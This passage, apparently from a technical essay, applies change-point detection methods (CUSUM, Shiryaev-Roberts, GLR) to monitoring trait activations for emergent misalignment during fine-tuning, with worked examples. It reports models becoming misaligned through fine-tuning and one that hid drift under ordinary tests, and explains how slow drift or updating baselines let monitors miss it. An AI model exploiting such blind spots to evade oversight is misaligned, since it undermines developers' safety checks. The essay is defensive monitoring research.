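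*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. In most of its experiments, models became more misaligned as their training loss fell. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning schedules (29, according to the abstract), which change the size of the training steps during a run. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss, and the apparent exceptions shrank as they added test questions.

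The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues used harmful advice for their schedules, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found little separation with harmful advice. Training loss and task performance can also differ, since the loss may keep falling after a model has mastered the task. Stopping early seems most promising when the training task is very different from the behaviour of concern.

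Customers of closed models often have no access to intermediate checkpoints. For this case, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, so that each step changed the model less. This is a decent but partial fallback, which kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

When checkpoints are available, choosing the right one still takes a lot of behavioural testing. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 completions per model for each evaluation. They suggest that weight-based monitoring could automate the choice, and cite Fierro and Roger's method, which compares weight updates with a direction linked to misalignment. Evidence for that method so far comes only from models with about 7 billion parameters.

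An activation alarm that goes off only when behaviour changes could be as useful as one that goes off earlier. If an engineer saves a checkpoint every ten steps and the alarm goes off at step 40, they can go back to step 30 and lose only ten steps of training. Earlier warning matters more if they keep only the latest checkpoint, or if the earlier checkpoint has already drifted in a way the behavioural test doesn't detect.

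Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B may be an example of such hidden drift. It looked safe on the ordinary test, but under adversarial prompts it behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse only about as much as its secure-code counterpart. Comparing trait readings from both early-stopped models with those from their secure-code counterparts could show whether the Qwen model had already drifted while its ordinary answers still looked safe.

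## What does change-point theory say about false alarms and detection delay?

Change-point theory quantifies how much delay in detecting a change is needed to keep false alarms rare. It began in the 1920s and 1930s with factory quality control, where engineers wanted to notice quickly that a process had gone wrong. The same mathematics applies to any series of readings that arrive one at a time, such as trait readings from successive checkpoints.

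### The change-point problem

In the classical problem, readings x₁, x₂, … arrive one at a time. Each is drawn independently, from a probability distribution f₀ before the change point and from a different distribution f₁ from then on. The designer of the alarm knows f₀ and f₁, but not when the change will happen or whether it will happen at all. After each reading, a stopping rule either raises the alarm or waits for the next reading, based only on the readings so far.

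For a fine-tuning run, f₀ would describe how a trait reading varies between checkpoints while the model's disposition stays the same, and f₁ how it varies after drift. Real runs break the classical assumptions because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, drift can build up slowly, and nobody knows f₁ in advance. A monitor would therefore probably perform worse than the classical results suggest.

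*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated series to show the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. At reading 500, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see in a plot. A standard alarm with a threshold of 2 detects the rise 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

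### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, the average number of readings before the alarm goes off when nothing ever changes. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate.

A bad alarm rule can still have a long mean time to false alarm. Suppose a rule raises a false alarm at the first reading in half of all series and at reading 519 in the other half. Its mean time to false alarm is 260 readings, yet it would raise a false alarm in half of all short runs. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, therefore doubt that the mean is enough unless the chance of a false alarm is about the same at every reading. This condition roughly holds for the common rules when the readings are independent and false alarms are rare, but it can fail when the readings depend on each other.

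Delay is harder to define because it can vary with the change point. Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian version, from the early 1960s, treats the change point as random with a known distribution. Usually the chance that the change comes at the next reading, if it hasn't come yet, is a constant ρ. One can then average the delay over all possible change points and calculate the probability that the alarm comes before the change. Shiryaev proved that the best rule updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises the alarm once this probability is high enough. A company could estimate ρ from records of many fine-tuning runs, but only if it had seen drift in some of them.

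Without such a distribution, the change point is a fixed but unknown number ν, and theorists look at the worst case. Moshe Pollak's measure takes each possible change point in turn and averages the delay over the series in which no alarm has gone off yet. It then picks the change point with the longest average:

Pollak's delay = max over ν of E[T − ν | T ≥ ν]

Here T is the reading at which the alarm goes off and E means the average. Gary Lorden's earlier measure also assumes the least favourable readings before the change:

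Lorden's delay = max over ν and over x₁, …, x(ν−1) of E[(T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x(ν−1)]

The plus sign means that a negative delay, from an alarm before the change, counts as zero.

Lorden's measure never gives a shorter delay than Pollak's, and Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider it too pessimistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, defends it on the grounds that whatever causes the change may depend on earlier readings, as if an opponent could watch them and choose the worst moment. Lorden's measure also covers such changes, while Shiryaev's and Pollak's assume that the timing is unrelated to the earlier readings.

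Pollak's assumption seems reasonable for a fine-tuning run with fixed data and settings, if random variation in the readings is unrelated to when drift starts. If an engineer adjusts the learning rate or the data in response to the readings, the readings help determine when drift starts, so Lorden's measure is safer.

### How CUSUM works

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is an alarm rule that E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It scores each reading by its log-likelihood ratio, log f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is positive when the reading is more probable after the change than before it.

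After the change, the average score is D(f₁‖f₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. Before the change, the average score is −D(f₀‖f₁), which is negative.

If the change had happened at reading k, the evidence for it by reading n would be the sum of the scores from k to n. Since k is unknown, CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. This would be tedious to recompute each time, but there is a shortcut. The best sum ending at reading n either extends the best sum ending at the previous reading or starts afresh, so

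W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + log f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)), with W(0) = 0

The alarm goes off when W(n) reaches a threshold b.

Before the change, the scores lower W on average, but it can't fall below zero, so it stays near zero and climbs briefly when a few high readings happen to come together. After the change, the scores raise W on average until it crosses b. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would leave a large negative total that the evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

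The floor also makes CUSUM's worst case easy to find. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that W is zero if the change comes at the first reading, and zero or higher if it comes later. The average delay is therefore longest for a change at the first reading, whatever readings precede a later change. As a result, Lorden's and Pollak's measures give the same delay for CUSUM, and a developer who uses it doesn't have to choose between them.

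### Is CUSUM the best rule?

In 1971, Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible approaches 1 as the mean time to false alarm grows. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay, by Lorden's measure, at every false-alarm rate. Both proofs assume independent readings and known distributions.

On Pollak's measure, no one had found the optimal rule in general when Polunchenko and Tartakovsky surveyed the field. A strong candidate comes from the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which adds up the evidence for all possible change points instead of picking the best one:

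R(n) = (1 + R(n−1)) × f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), with R(0) = 0

The alarm goes off when R(n) reaches a threshold A. Shiryaev's Bayesian rule approaches this rule as ρ shrinks to zero. When false alarms are rare, starting R at a carefully chosen positive number brings the rule's delay, by Pollak's measure, very close to the minimum.

The ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which starts from zero, is exactly optimal for a different task, where a monitor runs for a long time, restarts after each false alarm, and the real change comes only in the distant future. In that setting, it gives the shortest average detection delay for a given mean time to false alarm. The setting resembles continuous monitoring of a computer network more than a single short fine-tuning run.

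An even simpler rule, Walter Shewhart's control chart, uses only the latest reading. Because it discards earlier evidence, it is slow to detect small changes, but it is optimal for maximising the chance of catching a change at the very reading where it happens. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, notes that criteria based on average delay put no hard limit on how long a delay can be. This is a concern for a fine-tuning run, because an alarm that would have gone off after the last checkpoint is a missed detection.

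### What do fewer false alarms cost?

Raising CUSUM's threshold has very different effects on false alarms and delay. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, give a short proof that the mean time to false alarm is at least exp(b), so it grows exponentially with the threshold. The delay grows only in proportion to b, because after the change W climbs by D(f₁‖f₀) per reading on average:

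delay ≈ b / D(f₁‖f₀)

Choosing b as the logarithm of the desired mean time to false alarm gives

delay ≈ log(mean time to false alarm) / D(f₁‖f₀)

No rule can improve on this rate when false alarms are very rare.

For Gaussian readings with a standard deviation of 1 whose average jumps from 0 to μ, the score is μx − μ²/2 and the divergence is μ²/2. With a jump of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer raises b by 2.3 and adds about 4.6 readings to the delay. Halving the noise has a much larger effect because it doubles the jump in standard deviations, which cuts the delay to a quarter. Reducing noise is therefore a better first step toward faster alarms than accepting more false alarms.

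These formulas are first-order approximations, which leave out a roughly constant number of readings. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's Bayesian rule for a jump of one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of change at each reading. At a false-alarm probability of 5.9%, the average delay was 8.9 readings, compared with 5.6 from the rule's first-order formula. At a probability of 0.00056%, it was 27.6 readings, compared with 23.7 from the formula. An error of three or four readings is large when the whole run has only 13, though it would hardly matter in a series of thousands.

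### A run with 13 checkpoints

To apply the theory at the scale of a real fine-tuning run, suppose a run has 13 checkpoints, ten training steps apart, with one reading at each. The readings are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 until it suddenly jumps. The engineer wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) controls the probability of any false alarm before the series ends, which mean time to false alarm doesn't directly give. Its method of proof also gives a simple threshold for CUSUM.

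If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) of a reading averages exactly 1. Multiplying these ratios from a fixed starting point onwards is like playing a fair game with a stake of 1. The chance that the stake ever grows to exp(b) is at most 1/exp(b), a result known as Ville's inequality. For CUSUM to raise a false alarm, this has to happen from at least one of the 13 possible starting points, so

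chance of a false alarm in the run ≤ 13 / exp(b)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives exp(b) = 260 and b ≈ 5.56. The mean time to false alarm is then at least 260 readings, or 20 full runs.

The bound overstates the chance of a false alarm because it counts neighbouring starting points separately, even though they tend to reach the threshold together. For these Gaussian readings, the true chance is about 1% or lower. An engineer who set the threshold by simulation could use a lower one and get earlier alarms.

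Huang and Veeravalli don't assume that the length of the series is known, so they let the threshold rise over time. One of their thresholds would start at about 3.5 here and reach 8.6 by the last checkpoint. It would exceed the constant threshold of 5.56 by the third reading, so a constant threshold makes more sense when the length of the run is known.

The table gives the average number of changed readings needed to raise the alarm, including the one that triggers it. Some papers count one fewer. The upper limit comes from Flynn and Yoo's bound, which adds an allowance for noise and for overshooting the threshold. The last column is for an alarm that goes off when any single reading exceeds 2.66, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over 13 readings.

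| Size of jump, in standard deviations | Divergence | CUSUM, first-order estimate | CUSUM, upper limit | Single-reading alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

CUSUM detects a jump of three standard deviations in one or two checkpoints, and the single-reading alarm does about as well. For a jump of one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 11 checkpoints, or 110 training steps, which is nearly the whole run. The single-reading alarm takes roughly twice as long. A rough calculation suggests that CUSUM would miss a jump this small in between a quarter and a third of runs, even if the jump came at the first checkpoint.

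Detection delay also reduces any lead time over behaviour, because the delay counts from the moment the readings change. Suppose the readings jump by one standard deviation, and a behavioural test shows harm 50 steps later. The CUSUM alarm would go off about 60 steps after the behavioural test on average. With a jump of three standard deviations, it would go off 30 to 40 steps before the test. An earlier change in the activations is therefore useful only if it is large compared with the noise.

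### CUSUM by hand

A jump of two standard deviations best shows how CUSUM accumulates evidence. For a jump of this size, a reading x scores 2x − 2, so a reading above 1 raises W and one below 1 lowers it. In the invented series below, the jump comes at reading 7. The last column shows the Shiryaev-Roberts total.

| Reading | x | Score, 2x − 2 | CUSUM, W | Shiryaev-Roberts, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
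| 1 | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −3.6 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 307 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 1,862 |

A high value at reading 3 raises W to 0.8, but the next reading returns it to zero. W builds up from reading 7 onwards and passes 5.56 at reading 9. The alarm therefore needed three readings from after the change, close to the estimate of 2.8. No single reading exceeds 2.66, so the single-reading alarm would not have gone off yet.

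CUSUM also estimates when the change happened. W was last at zero at reading 5, so the most likely change point is reading 6, which is one reading too early. An engineer who trusted this estimate would go back to checkpoint 5, which in this case predates the change.

The same kind of argument that set CUSUM's threshold gives Shiryaev-Roberts a threshold of 260 for the 5% limit. It goes off at reading 8, one checkpoint earlier than CUSUM. When the thresholds are matched this way, it can never go off later than CUSUM, because it sums the evidence over all starting points, and that sum is at least as large as the biggest single term, which is what CUSUM uses. Its actual false-alarm rate is higher than CUSUM's but still within the 5% limit. For a run this short, the earlier alarm may justify the higher rate.

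### Would more frequent checkpoints help?

If the engineer saved a checkpoint every two steps instead of every ten, the run would have 65 readings. The threshold for the same 5% limit would rise only to log(65/0.05) ≈ 7.2. For a jump of one standard deviation, the estimated delay would be about 14 readings, which is more than before but covers 29 training steps instead of 110.

This is a large gain for some storage and a few thousand extra prompts, since Nghiem and colleagues' readings take 115 prompts per checkpoint. But it depends on the noise in each reading being independent. Checkpoints two steps apart have nearly the same weights, so much of the error in one reading is likely to recur in the next, which would make the real gain smaller.

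## How long does it take to detect a gradual drift?

The delays in the previous section apply to a reading that jumps to a new level and stays there. A trait reading is more likely to climb over several checkpoints, as it did for about 60 steps in Nghiem and colleagues' LoRA runs. A slow climb looks almost exactly like noise at first, so an alarm takes longer to detect it. It is also less clear when the change begins, which makes the delay harder to measure.

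### How evidence builds up on a ramp

Suppose a reading has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean climbs by s at every checkpoint once drift begins. A Gaussian reading whose mean has moved by μ provides μ²/2 of evidence on average, so the nth reading of the climb provides s²n²/2. Adding these up gives

total evidence after n readings = (s²/2) × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ s²n³/6

The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches the threshold b, so

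n ≈ (6b/s²)^(1/3)

*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) derives the same cube-root formula for networks of sensors, and its simulations fit the formula well. When 10 of 100 sensors drifted, a ninefold increase in slope cut the average delay from 54.15 readings to 12.74, a factor of 4.25, compared with the 4.33 predicted by the formula.

The evidence grows with the cube of time, so the first half of the wait provides only an eighth of the total. With s = 0.1, the first five checkpoints provide about 0.28, or 5% of the 5.56 needed for a 5% false-alarm limit over 13 checkpoints.

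At that threshold, a climb of 0.5 standard deviations per checkpoint takes about 5 checkpoints to detect. A climb of 0.1 takes about 15, which is longer than the run. Even if this slower drift began at the first checkpoint, the evidence would average only 4.1 by the last one, and the alarm would go off in roughly a third of runs. If drift began halfway through, with seven checkpoints left, the climb would have to be about 0.28 per checkpoint for the average evidence to reach the threshold by the end of the run.

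Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 12% to the detection delay for a ramp, compared with 41% for a jump. But reducing noise also has a smaller effect on a ramp, where halving it cuts the delay by 37% instead of 75%.

Saving a checkpoint every two steps instead of every ten would also cut the delay for the slower climb from about 149 steps to 95, if the noise in each reading were independent.

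*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends this reasoning to other shapes of drift. The method is to add up the average evidence after the change and find the time at which the total reaches the logarithm of the required mean time to false alarm. When false alarms are very rare, no rule can have a worst-case average delay shorter than this time, to a first approximation. If the drift fades instead of growing, the delay can become very long, and if it fades fast enough, the total may never reach that logarithm.

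Drift that levels off can be nearly as hard to detect. Suppose a reading climbs for six checkpoints and then stays level, roughly as in the LoRA runs. If it climbed by 0.5 standard deviations per checkpoint, the alarm would still go off during the climb. At 0.1 per checkpoint, the reading would level off at 0.6 standard deviations, and the alarm would take about 34 checkpoints to go off.

### When does a gradual change begin?

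With a jump, the reading starts to move and reaches its new level at the same moment. With a ramp, one could date the change to the start of the climb or to the point where the reading crosses a level that matters, such as one linked to bad behaviour in earlier runs. The table compares the two dates for a level of 2 standard deviations, ignoring noise and using the same threshold of 5.56.

| Climb per checkpoint | Checkpoints from start of climb to alarm | Average reading at alarm | Checkpoints from crossing 2.0 to alarm |
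|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.5 | −5.1 |

The slowest drift takes by far the longest to detect after the climb begins, but its alarm still comes five checkpoints before the crossing.

The choice of definition also changes what counts as a false alarm. An alarm during the climb but before the crossing is a correct detection under the first definition and a false alarm under the second. The slowest drift in the table triggers such an alarm, which is 15 checkpoints late under the first definition.

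In fine-tuning, it is awkward to define the change as the moment a trait reading starts to climb, because harmless training moves these readings too. Nearly every run would contain a change, and an alarm on a harmless run would count as a correct detection. Defining the change as the moment the reading crosses a set level allows for harmless drift, but someone has to choose the level. The false-alarm rate then has to include alarms on runs that climb almost to the level and stop.

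Lead times can mix the two definitions. Researchers usually say behaviour has changed when the misalignment rate crosses 6%. If they compare that crossing with an alarm designed to detect when the monitor's readings start to climb, the comparison favours the monitor even if both measures drift together.

### Does a CUSUM designed for jumps still work?

An ordinary CUSUM, which adds up scores and resets to zero when the sum turns negative, detects ramps surprisingly well. If an engineer tunes it to a jump of δ, it scores each reading as δx − δ²/2. On a ramp, the average score becomes positive once the mean passes δ/2, which takes δ/(2s) checkpoints. The scores then grow steadily, and their sum reaches b after about √(2b/(δs)) more:

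delay ≈ δ/(2s) + √(2b/(δs))

The delay is shortest when δ is (2bs)^(1/3), which gives a delay of (6.75b/s²)^(1/3). That is only 4% longer than for a rule designed for exactly this ramp. The next table shows how much a poor choice of δ lengthens the delay, again ignoring noise.

| Climb per checkpoint | Rule designed for this ramp | CUSUM for a jump of 1 | CUSUM for a jump of 2 | CUSUM for a jump of 3 |
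|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 21.1 |

In these examples, tuning CUSUM for too small a jump delays detection by less than one checkpoint, while tuning it for too large a jump can delay detection by six. This supports the common advice to tune CUSUM to the smallest shift that matters. But the slowest drift takes longer than a 13-checkpoint run to detect, whatever the choice of δ.

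Similarly, in simulations by Cao and colleagues, their slope rule detected ramps only slightly sooner than rules designed for jumps, but it was much better at estimating when the drift had begun. If the monitored score climbs by 0.1 standard deviations per checkpoint, a CUSUM tuned to a jump of 1 doesn't start to build up until about five checkpoints after the drift begins. An engineer who restored the model from the estimated change point would get one that had already drifted by half a standard deviation.

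### Rules for an unknown slope

The formulas above compare known slopes, but an engineer rarely knows how fast a model will drift. One simple option is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Xie and colleagues give as

Z(n) = λx(n) + (1 − λ)Z(n−1)

The alarm goes off when Z passes a limit. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old readings lose weight. With λ = 0.2, the noise in Z settles at a third of the noise in a single reading, but on a steady climb Z trails the true mean by up to four checkpoints. A smaller λ suits slower drift. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared EWMA with CUSUM and single-reading charts on steady climbs.

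A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) rule estimates the slope from the data. For each possible starting point, it finds the slope that best fits the readings since then and measures how much better this fits than no drift. If the reading has a mean of 0 before the drift, the test statistic is

U = (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

where x₁ is the first reading after the supposed start. Later readings get more weight because a ramp would have moved them further. The evidence for drift from that start is U²/2, and the rule uses the start with the most evidence.

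Fitting the slope gives noise more chances to look like drift, but in a short run this costs little. A 13-checkpoint run has only 91 combinations of a starting point and a current checkpoint. If the engineer looks only for upward drift and allows each combination a false-alarm chance of 0.05/91, the alarm goes off when U exceeds about 3.27. That corresponds to 5.3 units of evidence, close to the 5.56 used above. (Both thresholds are conservative, so the small difference doesn't mean that GLR is better.)

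GLR takes more computation than CUSUM because the best starting point can move backwards. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the mean grows exponentially after the change and the first three readings are 1, 0 and 10. After the second reading, the best starting point is reading 2. After the third, it moves back to reading 1, so the program can't discard earlier readings.

Many GLR rules limit the search to a window of recent readings. The window should be longer than the expected delay, or it may cut off the start of a slow climb before the alarm goes off. For 13 checkpoints, the engineer can search the whole run.

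GLR also has an advantage when drift levels off. In *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) studied a mean that changes over time and then settles. They proved that GLR performs best of the three charts when false alarms are rare, unless the final level equals one of two values that depend on how the charts are tuned.

### Allowing for harmless drift

None of these rules allows the baseline itself to move, which is a serious problem when harmless training moves it. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes*, instead design the alarm for the hardest acceptable case. The engineer sets an upper bound θ on how far the mean might move without harm, and a lower bound μ on where it will be after a harmful change. For Gaussian readings with a standard deviation of 1, each reading then scores

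(μ − θ)x − (μ² − θ²)/2

With θ = 0.5 and μ = 1.5, this is x − 1. Under the model's assumptions, the false-alarm guarantee holds for any baseline that stays at or below 0.5, even if it varies. The approximate delay guarantee holds for any change that raises the mean to 1.5 or higher. Neither guarantee covers means between 0.5 and 1.5, and a slow ramp could stay in that range for ten checkpoints.

Tolerating harmless drift delays the alarm. A CUSUM tuned to a jump of 1 scores each checkpoint as x − 0.5. If it also allows for 0.5 of harmless drift, a ramp has to climb 0.5 further before the scores turn positive. This adds one checkpoint to the delay at a slope of 0.5, and five at a slope of 0.1.

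Both bounds can also vary over time. An engineer with records of harmless runs could set θ at each step to the highest value any of those runs reached at that step, so that the alarm would respond only to greater drift.

Hou and colleagues also cover several streams of readings, such as those for the seven traits. If any combination of the traits might drift, there are 127 possible combinations, which raises the threshold for a 13-checkpoint run from 5.56 to about 10.4. When only one trait climbs by 0.1 per checkpoint, the detection delay grows from 15 checkpoints to 18. When all seven climb at that rate, their combined evidence cuts the delay to about 10. This assumes independent noise in the seven readings, so the real gain would probably be smaller because the trait directions overlap.

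### Why an updating baseline can hide slow drift

Some monitors compare each reading with recent ones instead of a fixed starting value. This lets them adapt to harmless changes, but they also adapt to slow harmful ones. If the baseline is the average of the previous five checkpoints, it trails a steady climb by three checkpoints. If the reading climbs by 0.1 per checkpoint, the gap between it and the baseline levels off at 0.3, however far the model drifts. A CUSUM tuned to a jump of 1 needs an average gap above 0.5 before its scores turn positive, so it would raise an alarm only by chance.

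Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it is even worse. Cao and colleagues point out that this turns a ramp into a constant shift but doubles the variance of the noise. Measured against that larger noise, a climb of 0.1 standard deviations per checkpoint becomes a shift of only 0.07 standard deviations. A CUSUM that treated these differences as independent would need about 2,200 readings to detect it. In simulated data from a failing aircraft engine, they found that a clear upward trend became almost invisible after they took differences.

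Measuring against a fixed baseline captures the full drift, but also any lasting harmless shift. If harmless training permanently raises a reading by 0.5, the scores of a CUSUM tuned to a jump of 1 average zero, so the sum no longer tends to fall back down. A larger harmless shift makes a false alarm almost certain if the run lasts long enough.

An error in the baseline has the same effect. The average of four readings has a standard error of 0.5, which is enough to cause this problem if the estimate is too low.

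In fine-tuning, the original model predates any drift from the new training, so an engineer can measure it as carefully as needed and keep it as the reference. This is an advantage over other settings, where the baseline must first be estimated from a stable period. For example, Liang and colleagues estimated a baseline from 20 days of flat COVID-19 case counts in the early summer of 2021 and kept it fixed. Their windowed GLR rule then detected a new wave in three parts of the United States around late July.

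### When the alarms failed on conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), a study of long conversations, found that a quiet period isn't always available. The study is relevant because it tested whether alarm rules tuned on one model worked on others. However, the models' weights never changed, and the signals came from the models' answers, not their activations.

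Each dialogue had 100 turns, in which the model kept track of something like a budget or a warehouse's stock and answered questions that had exact answers. For each model, 18 dialogues had scheduled changes in difficulty and 12 kept the same difficulty throughout.

When the models saw the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions got no harder, so the dialogues meant as a stable baseline were drifting too. In most configurations, no alarm threshold on accuracy met the 5% false-alarm target.

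Şenol then replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, which prevented the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. Rules developed on GPT-4o-mini still transferred poorly to the other two models:

| Rule | Drifting dialogues caught, Llama-3 70B | False alarms, Llama-3 70B | Drifting dialogues caught, Gemma 3 12B | False alarms, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
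| CUSUM on accuracy | 6 of 18 | – | 1 of 18 | – |
| Threshold on logical coherence | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The "false alarms" columns count alarms in dialogues of constant difficulty. For Llama, the coherence rule went off in 61% of the drifting dialogues and 50% of the constant ones, so an alarm is very weak evidence that the dialogue was drifting. For Gemma, the rule distinguished the two kinds of dialogue better but still went off in a quarter of the constant ones. Another disadvantage of the CUSUM was that it needed the correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

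The CUSUM's design explains part of its failure. The scheduled changes were sudden, but the rule used a 20-turn moving average, which turns a sudden drop into a gradual decline over 20 turns. It also couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although many of the changes came at turn 34.

In a later check, Şenol removed the averaging and used turns 1–30 as a fixed baseline. CUSUM on accuracy then detected 14 of 18 drifting dialogues for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 constant dialogues. CUSUM on coherence detected only 5 drifting dialogues for Llama and 8 for Gemma, usually later than CUSUM on accuracy.

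A single dialogue also contained too little evidence. In simulations, the detectors reliably caught drops in accuracy of about 50 percentage points, while the real drops were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six dialogues lowered the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10.

Trait readings already average over many prompts, so the closest equivalent to pooling dialogues would be to repeat the whole fine-tune with different seeds.

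## How should an alarm be set for a real fine-tuning run?

No published study seems to have run a sequential alarm rule on activation readings from successive fine-tuning checkpoints. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, came closest. They trained a small language model from scratch and compared the probabilities it gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at each checkpoint. They then used a version of CUSUM and a second method to estimate when the two separated. But they analysed the finished run, so their method couldn't have raised an alarm during it. The two methods also disagreed widely. In nine grammatical categories where the correct preference emerged late, the CUSUM version put the separation at step 20,367 on average, compared with step 6,994 for the other method.

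*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a discussion piece without experiments, makes a general case for this kind of monitoring. A deployed model's prompts, users, tools and weights all change over time, so a test before release doesn't guarantee how the model will behave later. Xie proposes choosing a score tied to safety or performance, estimating how it normally varies, and applying an alarm rule that detects lasting departures. Xie favours scores based on observable interactions, because internal readings are specific to each model and outsiders often can't obtain them. A developer fine-tuning a model can obtain them, so the main difficulty is calibration, and a training run violates several assumptions of textbook calibration.

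### A baseline that moves

Harmless training also moves the readings, so their normal values change during a run. An engineer can estimate the normal value at each step by averaging the readings from several matched benign runs, then monitor how far the real run departs from it. Nghiem and colleagues did something similar for long runs by giving their alarm the step number as an input and adding a long harmless run to the calibration data.

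The harmless data should closely resemble the real data. Kaplan had an open model write prudent answers to 6,000 financial questions, matched in length and tone to the risky ones, but still warns that differences in style may remain. A company usually doesn't know which of its examples are bad, if any, so it could have a trusted model answer the same prompts, or use earlier fine-tunes that passed thorough behavioural tests. It should test the benign runs too, because even fine-tuning on school mathematics pushed Mistral past the 6% limit at some checkpoints.

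### The noise is between runs

In Kaplan's repeat runs, the random seed moved the readings far more than the choice of test prompts did, so adding prompts barely reduces the noise. If the standard deviation across runs is 11% of the full shift and the prompts add 2%, the total is 11.2%, and removing the prompt noise entirely would only lower it to 11%.

The seed gaps give a rough idea of how small a shift an alarm could detect. The gap between two runs is typically about √2 times the standard deviation of one run. An alarm that goes off when a final reading is 1.64 standard deviations beyond the benign average has a 5% chance of a false alarm for a single trait. The table applies this to Kaplan's readings for Qwen.

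| Trait | Gap between two seeds | Estimated standard deviation | Chance of alarm, 25% dose | Chance of alarm, 50% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 12% | 8% | 72% | over 99% |
| Power-seeking | 16% | 11% | 55% | over 99% |
| Corrigibility | 21% | 15% | 33% | 80% |
| Confidence | 22% | 16% | 21% | 73% |

These figures assume Gaussian noise and a perfectly known benign average, and each standard deviation comes from a single pair of runs, so the figures could easily be off by a factor of two. The table leaves out harmlessness because its gap was only 2%. Taken literally, that gap would make even the 25% dose a shift of 38 standard deviations, which is hard to believe from one pair of runs.

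Noise from the seed also persists within a run. If a seed has pushed the power-seeking reading up by step 40, the reading will probably still be up at step 50. This violates the assumption of independent readings behind CUSUM's threshold. In the extreme case, a harmless run has the same error of x standard deviations at all 13 checkpoints. A CUSUM tuned to a jump of one standard deviation then adds x − 0.5 each time and reaches its threshold of 5.56 if x is above about 0.93. That would happen in about 18% of harmless runs, compared with about 1% or lower when the errors are independent.

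The best repair is to treat the whole run as one observation. The engineer applies the alarm rule to each benign run, records the highest score it reaches, and sets the threshold at the highest of these maxima. If a new harmless run is comparable to n earlier ones, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so

chance of a false alarm in the new run ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

Nineteen benign runs are enough to limit the false alarm rate to 5%, whatever the distribution of readings and the dependence between checkpoints. But the 5% is an average over sets of 19 runs, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. The runs also have to vary as much as real ones do. Nineteen runs that differ only in seed, all on one dataset, would not measure how readings differ between harmless datasets.

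Nineteen extra fine-tunes may be too expensive for a large model. With five, an engineer could assume that the maxima follow a Gaussian distribution and set the threshold 2.3 sample standard deviations above their mean. The target is still a 5% false-alarm rate, but five runs are too few to test the Gaussian assumption.

### Monitoring several traits at once

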